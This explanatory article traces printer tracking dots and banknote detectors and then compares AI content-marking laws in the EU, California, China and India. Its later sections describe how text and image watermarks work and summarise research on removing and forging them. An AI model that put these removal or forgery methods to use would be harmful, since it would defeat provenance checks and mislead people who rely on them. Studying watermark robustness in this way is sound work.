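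When Photoshop refuses a designer's scan of a banknote, the designer may lose an afternoon's work, but the refusal does not identify them to the police or the central bank.

### From forged euros to other documents

Police used tracking dots to investigate crimes other than counterfeiting before most people knew the dots existed. In the Dutch case that made the dots widely known in 2004, the railway police were looking for forged train tickets. This wider use later spread to Europol, the EU's police agency.

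Europol's first project was a "bitmap register" for information on counterfeit currency from traceable colour copiers, described in a Europol report from 2000 that *Tracking dots in printers* quotes. By 2003 Europol had persuaded the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, to fund an intelligence centre for BITMAP, the police's decoding software. The centre's database would hold decoded dots together with "investigative data including personal data of companies and persons". Member states were to contribute all their existing BITMAP data, as far as national laws allowed.

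The governments may not have understood what they were funding. According to the Council document, BITMAP was based on identifying "offset processes" used "inter alia" (among other things) for counterfeiting banknotes. Offset printing uses presses, which do not add tracking dots, so this was a misleading description of a system for tracing copiers and laser printers. The words "inter alia" also allowed for work unrelated to banknotes.

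According to the same history, Europol was handling more requests about documents than about forged euros by 2007. The history relies mainly on government records, but it does not give the number of requests or say what kinds of documents they concerned. The forgery section of Europol's *Annual Report 2007* (2008) covers counterfeit euros and payment-card fraud, and does not mention BITMAP or requests about documents. This is weak evidence against the claim, since a brief public overview could easily leave out a technical service, but the claim still depends on a single secondary source.

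The comparison is also easy to overinterpret. If few fake euros came from machines that print dots, a small number of requests about documents would be enough to outnumber those about euros. The documents may have been forged passports or visas, which are a natural concern for a unit that investigates counterfeiters because the two kinds of forgery can overlap closely. In June 2007, for example, Europol helped Spanish, Colombian and American investigators close an illegal print shop in Bogotá that produced fake euros and dollars, and they also found materials for counterfeiting French visas. The shop had printing plates, so dots were probably no help in finding it.

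Tracing a forged visa is still function creep, because governments and manufacturers introduced the dots to protect money. But it is much less alarming than tracing an anonymous letter, and there is no public evidence that Europol did that.

By 2009 Europol also offered to decode the dots itself and to train other police forces, according to *Tracking dots in printers*. Training events took place in Brussels, Lisbon and Romania, and Germany's federal police were supposed to teach a more advanced course. Czech police experts listed Ukraine and Turkey among the countries that most often asked for help. Russian police received training with support from Europol instructors. Police who learn to trace a forged banknote can use the same method to trace a leaflet, and Europol could not take the knowledge back if a government misused it.

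Banknote detectors take more work to extend to new purposes than tracking dots do. The printer has already put the dots on the document, so the police only need to start reading them. In 1994, two agents from the US Central Intelligence Agency asked Xerox whether the technology that stopped copiers from reproducing money could also protect classified documents. Crean told Quartz that he gave them some ideas but never learned whether the agency used them. For existing detectors to recognise its documents, the agency would have had to print a recognisable signal on them.

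### The European Commission's answer

In November 2007, Satu Hassi, a Finnish Green member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission whether manufacturers' practices regarding the dots, "including their disclosures to consumers", complied with EU data protection and consumer protection law, as Out-Law News' *Commissioner says printers could break human rights law* reported.

Franco Frattini, the commissioner for justice, freedom and security, replied on 23 January 2008 in *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission* (Frattini, 2008). He wrote that the Commission knew of no specific national or European law on tracking mechanisms in colour laser printers and copiers. He added that the information in the dots was not necessarily personal data, meaning data about an identified or identifiable individual, but that if someone could use it to identify individuals, this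 might violate their rights to privacy and to the protection of personal data. He pointed to the European Convention on Human Rights, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which applied regardless of the technology.

The condition in this answer matters because the serial number of a copy shop's printer identifies only a business, while that of a home printer may lead to one person. Whether the code counts as personal data could therefore depend on the printer and on who holds the records. Out-Law News noted that Europeans were still debating what the term "personal data" covered.

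The Register explained that Frattini stopped short of finding a breach because Hassi's question did not include evidence that anyone was using the dots to identify individuals. The EU had such evidence itself, because five years earlier the Council had agreed to fund a Europol database that would combine decoded dots with personal data. Frattini's reply does not mention the database, and there is no sign that he knew about it. He also did not answer the part of Hassi's question about consumer protection, which was the most likely to lead to a duty to inform buyers.

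EFF welcomed the reply and asked how hard the EU would press the United States over its secret agreements with manufacturers. It also asked whether the Americans were teaching European governments to decode the dots, and which other governments could already do so. European central banks and police had been deeply involved with the dots for years, although EFF was treating them as an American policy.

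The answer seems to have changed little. O'Brien told The Register that the EU could control imports but that a ban on printers with dots was unlikely. He hoped at most that the opinion would give European officials some leverage. Manufacturers did not abandon the dots, and no court or data-protection authority is known to have ruled on them.

One possible reason is that a good test case would be hard to find. The strongest claimant would be someone the police had identified through the dots, but that person would first have to learn that the police had used them. A manufacturer could also argue that it prints only a machine number and that the police connect it to a person. The General Data Protection Regulation replaced the 1995 directive in 2018, but it too applies only if someone can identify an individual from the data.

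### Reality Winner

On 5 June 2017, the news site The Intercept published a top-secret report by the US National Security Agency (NSA). About an hour later, the Department of Justice announced that the FBI had arrested Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, on suspicion of leaking it. Researchers then found yellow dots in the published scan, and many people assumed that the dots had led the FBI to Winner.

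Rob Graham, a security expert, decoded the dots with the tool that EFF had built for DocuColor printers. They showed that a printer with the serial number 29535218 had printed the page when its clock read 6:20 a.m. on 9 May 2017. Graham did this without the physical page or any help from the manufacturer or the government.

The FBI's affidavit, the sworn statement supporting Winner's arrest, describes a different way of identifying her. The Intercept had given the government a copy of the leaked report to confirm that it was authentic. According to Quartz, an FBI agent wrote that the pages appeared to have been folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out of a secure building. An internal audit found that six people, including Winner, had printed the report, and that she had emailed the news outlet from her work computer.

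EFF observed that the affidavit does not mention the dots and concluded that they may have played no part in the investigation. Graham's decoding cannot have led to the arrest, because it came afterwards. FBI agents could have read the dots privately before the arrest, but nothing public shows that they did, and they had little need to because the NSA's records had already narrowed the search to six people.

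Quartz pointed out that the dots could have been more useful if many more people had printed the report, or if the leaker had covered her tracks better. If 200 employees had printed it on 20 machines, for example, the serial number would have identified one machine, and the time could have identified one job in its log. But investigators would still have needed the agency's records. If the leaker had used a colour printer at home, they would have had to ask the manufacturer for its sales history, which might have been incomplete.

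The case is therefore good evidence that a published scan can expose when and where someone printed a document, but not that tracking dots have sent anyone to prison. It also shows that journalists can put a source at risk without knowing it. The Intercept could have avoided publishing the dots by retyping the text, although this would not have helped Winner, whom the FBI had already arrested.

### Whether the devices needed to be secret

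A forger who does not know about tracking dots will not avoid them, which helps the police, but will not be deterred by them either. Secrecy therefore fits badly with the National Research Council's hope that the codes would discourage casual counterfeiters. In a made-up example, if 100 office workers were tempted to copy a banknote, a secret code might lead the police to ten of them. A well-known code might deter 60 and send the other 40 to ink-jet printers, so the police would trace nobody but would have far fewer fakes to deal with.

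Xerox does not seem to have thought that publicity would ruin the dots. In 2004 the company was running a campaign about the science behind its products, and it asked Crean to present the codes as a neat security feature. Crean told Quartz that a public-relations employee sat across the desk during the PC World interview, "nodding at everything I said". He had talked about the codes in public a few times before and attracted little attention. Xerox told its salespeople to refer all questions to headquarters only after the article caused an uproar.

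The dots also kept working after EFF published the code. Nineteen years later, whoever printed the supposed Pokémon prototypes used a printer whose dots recorded the date. Most people don't follow news about printer forensics, and some who do will forget or fail to check. A mark can therefore remain useful against careless people long after experts have learned to read it.

Publishing the layout also let anyone read, mask or imitate the code. Better design could have reduced this problem. Cryptographers generally assume that an opponent will learn how a system works, so they try to make its security depend only on a secret key. A printer could have encrypted the serial number and time with a public key, which cannot decrypt what it encrypts. EFF could then have published the layout without letting everyone read the serial number and time on a page. The government would still have been able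 to trace people, and the encrypted message would have needed more dots than the DocuColor grid could hold.

A device that refuses requests is much harder to conceal. The first lawful user it blocks knows that something is wrong. Photoshop's customers exposed the CDS within months of the new version's release. The method is also hard to keep secret, because everyone who owns the product can test it as often as they like, as Kuhn and Murdoch did.

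Secrecy about the method may still have stopped a few people from removing the signal from a scan. But the first workarounds for Photoshop CS did not require knowing how the detector worked, so secrecy did not protect the CDS at its weakest point. The EURion circles have been public since 2002, and someone still thought they were worth printing on the Harvard Pilgrim cheques in 2025.

Secrecy about the dots did more damage to trust. EDRi reported that Canon received a German Big Brother Award, a mock prize for violating privacy, in 2004 for secretly adding the code. Secrecy also made it hard for elected politicians to limit a system they had barely heard of. If manufacturers had disclosed the dots when they introduced them, legislators could have decided which crimes justified reading the code, whether police needed a judge's permission, and how long Europol could keep the results.

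The suspicion now extends to printers that may not mark their pages. According to EFF, government documents describe a later generation of tracking that slightly rearranges the dots a printer would print anyway instead of adding new ones. Schoen told Quartz that some manufacturers had switched to it and that EFF had never found a way to detect it. EFF has offered to publish a statement from any manufacturer that its colour laser printers do not track users. Even if a manufacturer accepted, customers could not reliably check the statement.

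## What AI marking laws require and whom the marks identify

The European Union, California, China and India have all published rules on how providers must mark AI output, so users can look up what is added, whereas printer owners never got a reliable account of what their machines add to a page. The EU requires only a mark showing that AI made or altered the content. The other three also require some kind of number, and whether it can be traced to a person depends largely on the provider's records.

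### The European duty

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark the output of generative systems in a machine-readable format and to make it detectable as artificial. In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) explained that providers must also offer a way to read the marks. Xerox's printer dots would not have met this requirement, because the company indicated that only the Secret Service could read them.

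Authorities can fine a provider that breaks the rule up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, the same day the EU's ban on "nudifier" systems began (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The EU rule has many exceptions. Under the guidelines, providers don't have to mark source code, image captions or messages that only machines read. They can also leave a text unmarked if the AI only corrected its spelling or translated it. But they must mark a summary, or a photograph in which AI has replaced someone's face. Systems that the law authorises for investigating crime are exempt, so the police could use an unmarked AI picture in an undercover operation.

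Some providers mark more than they have to. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), translations by its AI model Claude carry a watermark because Claude chooses every word. Anthropic also applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to one region. Adobe likewise applied banknote detection in Photoshop worldwide.

Under the guidelines, the marking duty focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content", and providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. They must delete any other personal data as soon as detection is finished. They don't have to record the content's full history.

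The EU therefore requires a category mark. However, the guidelines only interpret the law, and their legal status was provisional at first. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed formal adoption until translations were ready. The translations were available by 5 November on the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page.

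The instruction about creators has a firmer basis in EU data-protection law, which binds providers regardless of the guidelines. Under its principle of data minimisation, an organisation should collect no more personal data than it needs. In 2008, more than a decade after manufacturers introduced tracking dots, Frattini could say only that the same body of law might apply to them. For AI marks, the Commission explained how the law applies before the marking duty began.

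### The code of practice

The AI Act does not prescribe a marking technique. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which is voluntary, but an AI company that doesn't sign it still has to mark its output. Copier makers also joined their arrangement by agreement, but at that time legislation had only been threatened.

Signing the code makes it easier to show compliance. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. Under the guidelines, companies that don't sign should explain how their own measures compare with the code and can expect more requests for information. The code has 190 signatories, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*,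 although some signed only the part about labelling deepfakes and published text. The European Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the part for providers.

Signatories must mark most images, sound and video in two layers. The first is digitally signed, time-stamped metadata stating that AI generated or altered the content. The second is a watermark, which can remain after the metadata is lost. Text copied from a chatbot has no file to hold metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 150 words, needs neither, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI's watermarking still focused mainly on images and audio.

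The other fields are optional. The code encourages signatories to record the company, the AI system and the time of generation, and they may add the model's version. They should leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, as an illustrator who wants credit might. The code recommends keeping such information in a separate part of the metadata.

Even so, a marked image will usually reveal two of the optional details, because the signature lets anyone verify which provider signed the file and the time stamp shows when. A text watermark reveals less. Someone with Anthropic's key can estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a passage, but the watermark contains nothing about the user or the chat.

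Signatories may also keep a record of what their systems produce. With *logging*, a provider stores the output, and with *fingerprinting*, it stores a short summary computed from the output. Either record can show that an item came from the provider's system even after every mark is gone. It could also identify people if the provider stored account details beside each item. The code therefore limits these records to the output and gives users control over what providers log and how long they keep it. It also states that signatories make no general commitment to retain prompts.

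A reader with a suspicious picture may not know which provider's detector to try. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can use a shared detector, adopt a standard method for sending a query to the right detector, or add a public "signpost" to the content that shows which detector to use. A signpost might reveal which company's system made a picture, but it would not need to reveal which customer asked for it.

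### California's unique identifier

The academics who led the drafting of the code's marking rules said the rules align with California's AI Transparency Act, in a statement quoted in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*. California had postponed its law to 2 August 2026 to match the European date, according to LexBlog. But the two sets of rules differ in what they cover and what the mark must contain.

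California's law covers images, video and audio, but not text. It applies to services with more than one million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Violations carry a civil penalty of $5,000 each, as AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* records. The provider must offer users a visible label, which they can decline, but it has to include a hidden one. The text of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* lists what the hidden label must convey, as far as this is feasible and reasonable:

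- the provider's name
- the name and version number of the AI system
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content
- "a unique identifier"

The file can contain this information or link to a permanent web page that has it.

The list does not specify what the identifier must be unique to. A provider could put a random number on each picture and keep no record of who requested it, so the number could not be traced to a user. If the provider stored the user's account under that number, it would identify the user. A provider might also use one number for everything an account produces. Strangers could then tell that two anonymous pictures came from the same user, even if they could not learn the user's name.

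The law limits what the public can find out. Each provider must offer a free detection tool that reports information about the AI system but withholds "personal provenance data", as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains. The act defines this data to include unique service information that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. A number tied to an account seems to fit that definition, so the tool would have to withhold it.

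But the number would still be in the file, where other software might be able to read it, and the provider could still look it up. The California State Assembly notes that the act also restricts providers from keeping personal provenance data from files people upload for checking. That protects the person whose work someone else checks, but it does not stop a provider from recording which account made a picture.

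Starting in 2027, large online platforms must also check content for provenance data, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. From the same year, websites that host AI systems for others to use must not knowingly offer systems that omit the required disclosures, as Mayer Brown (2025) explained.

From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must let users of new models include a hidden disclosure in what they capture. A camera is more like a printer than a chatbot is, because it often has a single owner. A disclosure that contained the camera's serial number could therefore identify the owner, even if the owner had never opened an account.

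### China and India

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the European and Californian duties. The Measures require visible labels and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The hidden label must identify the content as synthetic and include the provider's name or code and a content number. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then log who received it and keep that log for at least six months.

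Like California's identifier, the content number contains no name, but Chinese providers are more likely to know who their users are. Under separate rules in force since January 2023, services that generate synthetic media must verify users' real identities, for example by phone or identity-card number, before letting them publish. If a provider has stored which account produced an item, the authorities can trace the content number to a verified person with a single request.

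India's IT rules, as amended in February 2026, require services for creating synthetic audio or pictures to label the results prominently and add permanent metadata or a similar mark. Where technically feasible, the metadata or mark must include a unique identifier for the service's "computer resource" that made or altered the content. A service that fails to comply can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

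India's identifier refers to the tool, so it is closer to a printer's serial number than to an account number. If a million people share the tool, the number doesn't show which of them made the content. However, the same rules require services to warn users that, if they break the law, the service may disclose their identity to a victim who complains. To do that, the service needs to know which user made the content, whatever the mark contains.

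### From a mark to a person

The provider's name alone could leave millions of possible users, but investigators can use it to work out which company to ask, as they did for printers with the police program BITMAP. The model's version narrows the search a little by showing roughly when someone made the content and, if only paying customers had access to that version, ruling out everyone else.

A time stamp narrows the search more when the service is less busy. Suppose a service produces 5 million images a day, or about 58 a second. A time stamp accurate to the minute would leave the provider with about 3,500 candidates, and one accurate to the second would leave about 58. If only 1% of the images came from the version named in the mark, the version and a time stamp accurate to the second would more often than not leave just one candidate. Fields that describe large groups can therefore identify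 a person when combined with the provider's records.

Records held by others can also help identify who made a picture. If the picture is marked with the provider's name and a time of 12:50, an employer could, without the provider's help, check its own network log for anyone who was using that service then.

A unique identifier makes finding the user much simpler if the provider has stored the number with the account. Without that record, even a perfect copy of the number is useless.

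| Information | DocuColor dots | EU code, for images | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Suggested by the pattern | Shown by the signature | Required | Required | Through the identifier |
| Model or version | Through the serial number | Optional | Required | Not listed | Not listed |
| Time | To the minute | Time of signing | Required | Not listed | Not listed |
| Unique number | Serial number of the machine | Not required | Required, but undefined | Number of the item | Number of the service's system |

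A printer's serial number never changes, so an investigator can use it to link two anonymous pages. California's identifier can be less revealing than the dots in this respect if providers give each file a different one, because an investigator could not use it to link two pictures.

Once someone asks the provider, though, the AI user may be easier to find than a printer's owner. The provider often has the customer's email address, payment card details and the IP addresses used to log in. Some accounts are under false names, and several people may share one, but the provider can still start its search with these records.

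Hosted services can also expose users whose output carries no identifying mark. Unlike printer manufacturers, many of these services keep a history of each customer's chats and pictures so that the customer can return to them. A provider could search these histories for a picture or a distinctive sentence and find the account that produced it. A category mark would show investigators which company's archive to search.

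Police who want a user's name must use their ordinary powers, because the marking rules in the EU and California give them no new power to demand it. In the United States, investigators can generally get the name on an online account with a subpoena, but they generally need a judge's warrant to get the contents of stored messages. Printer manufacturers, by contrast, identified machines for the police voluntarily.

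### Whose signature the metadata carries

Much of the signed metadata follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Camera and photo-editing software companies also use it. For example, when Claude produces an image file, Anthropic attaches a signed note that the file was made or processed with Claude. The note contains nothing about the user.

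A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key, which only they have, to compute a code from the file's contents. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the code is genuine and that nobody has changed the contents since. A certificate identifies the owner of the keys.

Whether the signature identifies a person therefore depends on who holds the key. If an AI provider signs every customer's pictures with one company key, the signature identifies only the provider. If every camera had its own permanent key, the signature would work like a serial number, and anyone could tell when two photographs came from the same camera. Manufacturers can avoid this by using each key only once, as Google does in its Pixel 10 phones.

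WITNESS, a group that helps people film human-rights abuses, has argued that marks should show how content was made without requiring the name of the person who made it. Someone who films police violence may want to prove the video is real but could be in danger if it carried their name. The EU guidelines take much the same position on AI content.

C2PA lets creators add their identity to a file, which is useful for a news photographer who wants credit. The EU and Californian marking rules don't require a name, but platforms or governments may later come to distrust files without one. People who need anonymity would then have to choose between safety and being believed.

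A smaller problem arises when people edit existing pictures. Signatories to the EU code must try to keep the metadata marks on files that users upload, which helps readers see that an earlier AI system altered a picture. But if the same record contains the photographer's name, the edited version might carry it too. The code allows providers to change metadata for legitimate processing, and its advice to keep personal information separate should make the name easier to leave out.

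### Who can read the marks

EFF needed several hundred sets of test pages to work out what printers were recording, but anyone can read C2PA metadata with a free tool. A researcher could also repeat EFF's experiment by making pictures from two accounts and checking whether each account's pictures share a number. If a provider quietly added an account number to its metadata, someone would probably notice.

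Text watermarks are harder to inspect because reading them requires the provider's secret key. The EU code lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts for now, since the results can be misleading. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the public can check files for free, but text detection is in private preview for selected companies and eligible bodies such as regulators, police, journalists and educational organisations. Ball (2026) objected in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most people who see marked content cannot access the detectors meant to inform them.

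This can put the writer at a disadvantage. A university with access could test a student's essay for Claude's watermark, but the student couldn't run the same test before handing it in or challenge the result afterwards. The student at least knows the watermark exists, and it doesn't reveal anyone's account.

People without the key must also trust the provider that a text watermark contains no hidden identifier. Regulators can get more evidence, because signatories must give them documentation and access to the marking and detection systems in response to a reasoned request. Anyone affected by a suspected breach can complain to an authority. Owners of colour printers had no such authority to check the dots for them.

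Online detectors create a privacy risk. Someone who finds an anonymous leaflet can check it for yellow dots at home with a blue lamp without anyone else knowing. If they have to upload a picture of the leaflet to an AI company's website, the company learns what they are reading and their internet address. Under the code, signatories must delete the uploaded content immediately after checking it and may keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time. A detector that runs on the reader's own computer would avoid the upload, and the Commission's guidelines describe this as the ideal.

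## Whether AI marks survive removal, forgery and unmarked models

Laws that require AI output to be marked achieve little if the marks disappear before anyone checks them, or if readers cannot trust the marks they find. Metadata is easily lost, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) points out, so these laws depend heavily on whether watermarks survive.

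### How a detector finds a watermark in text

A language model can often choose between several suitable next words, and a text watermark works by influencing that choice. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, the French AI company Mistral's December 2026 account of its own watermark, describes an early design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. At each step, a program splits the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words and makes the favoured ones more likely. The split depends on a secret key and the preceding text, so it keeps changing and readers don't notice a pattern. Anyone with the key can check for the watermark by repeating the splits and counting the favoured words.

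Suppose the scheme favours half the vocabulary and a passage has 200 words. Unmarked text would contain about 100 favoured words, give or take a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. If the detector counts 130, the score is:

z = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2

The count is 4.2 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. A detector with a threshold of 4 would report a watermark, and it would wrongly report one in only about one unmarked passage in 30,000. If someone rewrites the passage and 112 favoured words remain, the score falls to (112 − 100)/√50, or about 1.7. This is below the threshold, so the detector no longer reports a watermark. About one unmarked passage in 22 would score that high by chance.

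The score also depends on the passage's length. An unedited 100-word passage with the same 65% share of favoured words would score only 3, while a 400-word passage would score 6.

Favouring some words distorts the model's writing slightly. Newer schemes avoid this by leaving the probabilities alone and changing how the program picks among the words. Normally a random number determines whether the program calls a cold day "overcast" or "grey". In the version of Google's SynthID-Text that Anthropic uses, the key and a few preceding words determine the choice instead. Mistral compares this to generating coin tosses from a secret seed. The tosses look random, but someone who knows the seed can reproduce them. An ordinary coin would match 12 of them in a row only about once in 4,000 attempts.

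OpenAI released its own scheme, textGrain, in October 2026. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a China Science Daily article (樊, 2026), quotes an example from Li Xiang, the textGrain paper's first author, in which a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words are still equally likely, but a detector with the right key can look for the shift.

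None of these schemes works well when the model has little choice of words. Anthropic points out that only "Mathematica" is correct after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the watermark has no choice to influence. Much computer code is similarly constrained. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a person's essay, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected.

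### How much editing a text watermark survives

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's tests of the textGrain watermark. With the detector set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages, OpenAI detected the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words each) and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics.

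According to 樊, replacing 10% of the words in 400-token passages with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. One likely reason is that the scheme checks each word together with the preceding words, so each replacement can also disrupt the check on the words that follow. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of Claude's watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. OpenAI's results suggest that a text watermark can become unreliable long before the text is completely rewritten.

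Mistral reported that its watermark was detectable in 91–95% of 256-token passages, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In its comparison, the watermark did better than SynthID-Text and OpenAI's textGrain. OpenAI had found that textGrain matched or beat every scheme it tested, including SynthID-Text. Each company's tests favoured its own product, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

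The false-positive rate matters a great deal when the result could harm someone. If a university checked 10,000 essays that students had written without AI, a rate of 1% would produce about 100 false accusations, and a rate of 0.1% would produce about ten. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

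### SynthID and everyday changes to images

An image has far more room for a watermark than a paragraph does, because small changes to many pixels do not alter what the picture shows. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind marks its AI images. One neural network, the encoder, slightly changes the finished picture, and a second, the decoder, checks for those changes.

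The developers train the two networks together. The encoder marks some pictures, and the training program distorts both marked and unmarked ones, for example by cropping or compressing them. Training rewards the decoder for telling marked pictures from unmarked ones. If x is the original picture, f the encoder, g the decoder and t a random edit, then g(t(f(x))) should be "marked" and g(t(x)) should be "unmarked". The difference between x and f(x) must stay below a set limit, so that people don't notice the mark. A stronger mark would survive more editing and could carry more information, but it would be easier to see.

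The researchers tested SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 common edits, including rotations, filters, brightness changes and added text, and set the false-positive rate at 0.1%. The table compares it with WAM, a watermark from Meta that had the next-best overall results:

| Strength of the edits | SynthID-O marks found | WAM marks found |
|---|---|---|
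| Random | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| Strongest in the test | 99.72% | 83.37% |

In Google's tests of its own technology, the detector found 98% of the SynthID-O marks even when researchers combined several edits at full strength. Outside those tests, a SynthID watermark exposed a fabricated picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in July 2026. The watermark was still readable after people had taken screenshots of the picture and shared it on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

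Some AI edits are too slight to mark. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) gives the example of changing the colour of a small flower in the background of a photograph.

SynthID-O can also store 136 bits in a picture. That is ample for an identifying mark, since 33 bits would be enough to give every living person a different number. Gowal and colleagues propose using this capacity to distinguish companies that share the system.

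### Deliberate removal

A mark that survives cropping and compression may still fail when someone tries to remove it. A 2024 contest at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested this by asking participants to remove invisible watermarks without spoiling the pictures, as *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) explains. The organisers measured how many marks a detector could still find at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and scored image quality separately.

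The contest attracted 65 participants. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that the team in fifth place removed the marks from all 150 of its test images with little loss of quality. The team attacked StegaStamp, an older watermark that survived every case of added noise in Google DeepMind's later tests, even noise at full strength. A high score for surviving accidental damage is therefore weak evidence that a watermark will resist an attack.

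SynthID is newer, and its resistance to attack is less certain. In July 2026, Ars Technica ran an article headlined *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break*. The following month, *MarkNull* (2026) reported tests on 20 marked images from Google's Imagen 3 model. The mark withstood one type of attack but suffered "catastrophic failure" under more advanced ones.

Twenty images are a small sample. Google had not published its detection code, so the experimenters had to ask the Gemini chatbot whether each image had a mark. This test is imperfect because, as Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains, Gemini checks for SynthID but also uses its own reasoning when it answers. Still, the result is a serious warning, and Gowal and colleagues had already written that perfect security was impossible. They aimed to make attacks difficult and expensive, which may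 be enough to stop the kind of casual user that banknote detection could also stop.

### Marks on work that AI did not produce

Watermarks can also be forged. *MarkSec* (2026), an evaluation of attacks on text watermarks, defines forgery as producing text that the detector accepts as marked even though the real watermarking process did not create it. Forgery tends to be harder than removal because an attacker usually has to learn a good deal about the watermark first. However, *RLSpoofer* (2026), a tool for testing resistance to forgery, made human-style text look watermarked.

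An attacker can also alter text that has a genuine watermark. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a watermarked passage of praise that scored 0.95 on a detector. The passage still scored 0.85 after an attacker turned it into harsh criticism, and 0.92 when only the second half was changed. Readers could wrongly blame the AI provider for an insult that a person wrote.

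Making a watermark more robust can make forgery easier. A mark that survives harmless corrections may also survive the few changes needed to reverse a sentence's meaning. A study that the European Commission (2026) published in May therefore assesses separately how well a text mark survives editing and how hard it is to forge, and considers the existing techniques promising.

Gowal and colleagues trained SynthID's image watermark to produce a different pattern for each picture, so that an attacker cannot simply copy the mark from one picture to another. They also suggest keeping a fingerprint of every generated picture. A checker could then require both a valid watermark and a matching fingerprint, although the provider would have to store a very large number of fingerprints.

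Forged printer dots that encode another machine's serial number could direct suspicion at its owner. A forged AI mark does not point to anyone in particular, but it could persuade people that a genuine photograph of a crime is fake. Even an authentic mark can mislead, because it does not prove that AI invented the whole scene. Google also marks real photographs that people have edited with its AI tools.

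### How many systems mark their output

The latest known count of marking across many image generators predates the European duty. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used systems. They made at least two images with each one, read the documentation and any available code, and ran detection tools on the images. They found machine-readable marks in 19 systems, or 38%:

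| Type of system | Tested | Marked at least some images |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own models | 10 | 8 |
| Apps using another company's hosted model | 15 | 6 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 10 | 2 |
| Apps using others' models under their own brand | 15 | 3 |

Twelve systems added metadata and eight added an invisible watermark; Google's Gemini did both. Five of these 19 systems marked only some of their images. The true number of marked systems could be higher, because a researcher cannot detect a secret watermark without the right tool.

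The survey counted systems, so a little-known phone app had as much weight as ChatGPT. If the largest services mark their output, far more than 38% of AI images could carry a mark. More of the largest services have since adopted durable marks. OpenAI, which had relied on metadata for its images, added SynthID to them in May 2026 and to supported audio in July.

By November 2025, Google had marked more than 20 billion items with SynthID, by its own count. In October 2026, gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) reported a total of 180 billion, including items from partners such as OpenAI and Nvidia. These totals don't show what percentage of all AI images and videos are marked, because the overall number is unknown.

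AI companies mark text less consistently. Information Age reported in August that Google already watermarked most of its AI-generated text. OpenAI announced in October that it would mark eligible ChatGPT text by default only in the European Union. The text watermark is also off by default for businesses that use OpenAI's models in their own products, though they can turn it on.

### Models that users run themselves

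With an open-weight model, the user controls the step that adds the mark. Gowal and colleagues list the ability to "simply turn on or off" the watermark as an advantage of adding it after generation. This helps a provider update its system, but it also makes it easy for someone running the model on their own computer to leave the watermark out.

The survey shows how a mark can get lost between a model's developer and its users. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, two developers of open image models, used a public watermarking library, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no watermark in many products built on those models. They also tested five of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face through the site's own interface, and none marked its output. In most cases, the people who built the product had never added a watermark, so nobody needed to attack one.

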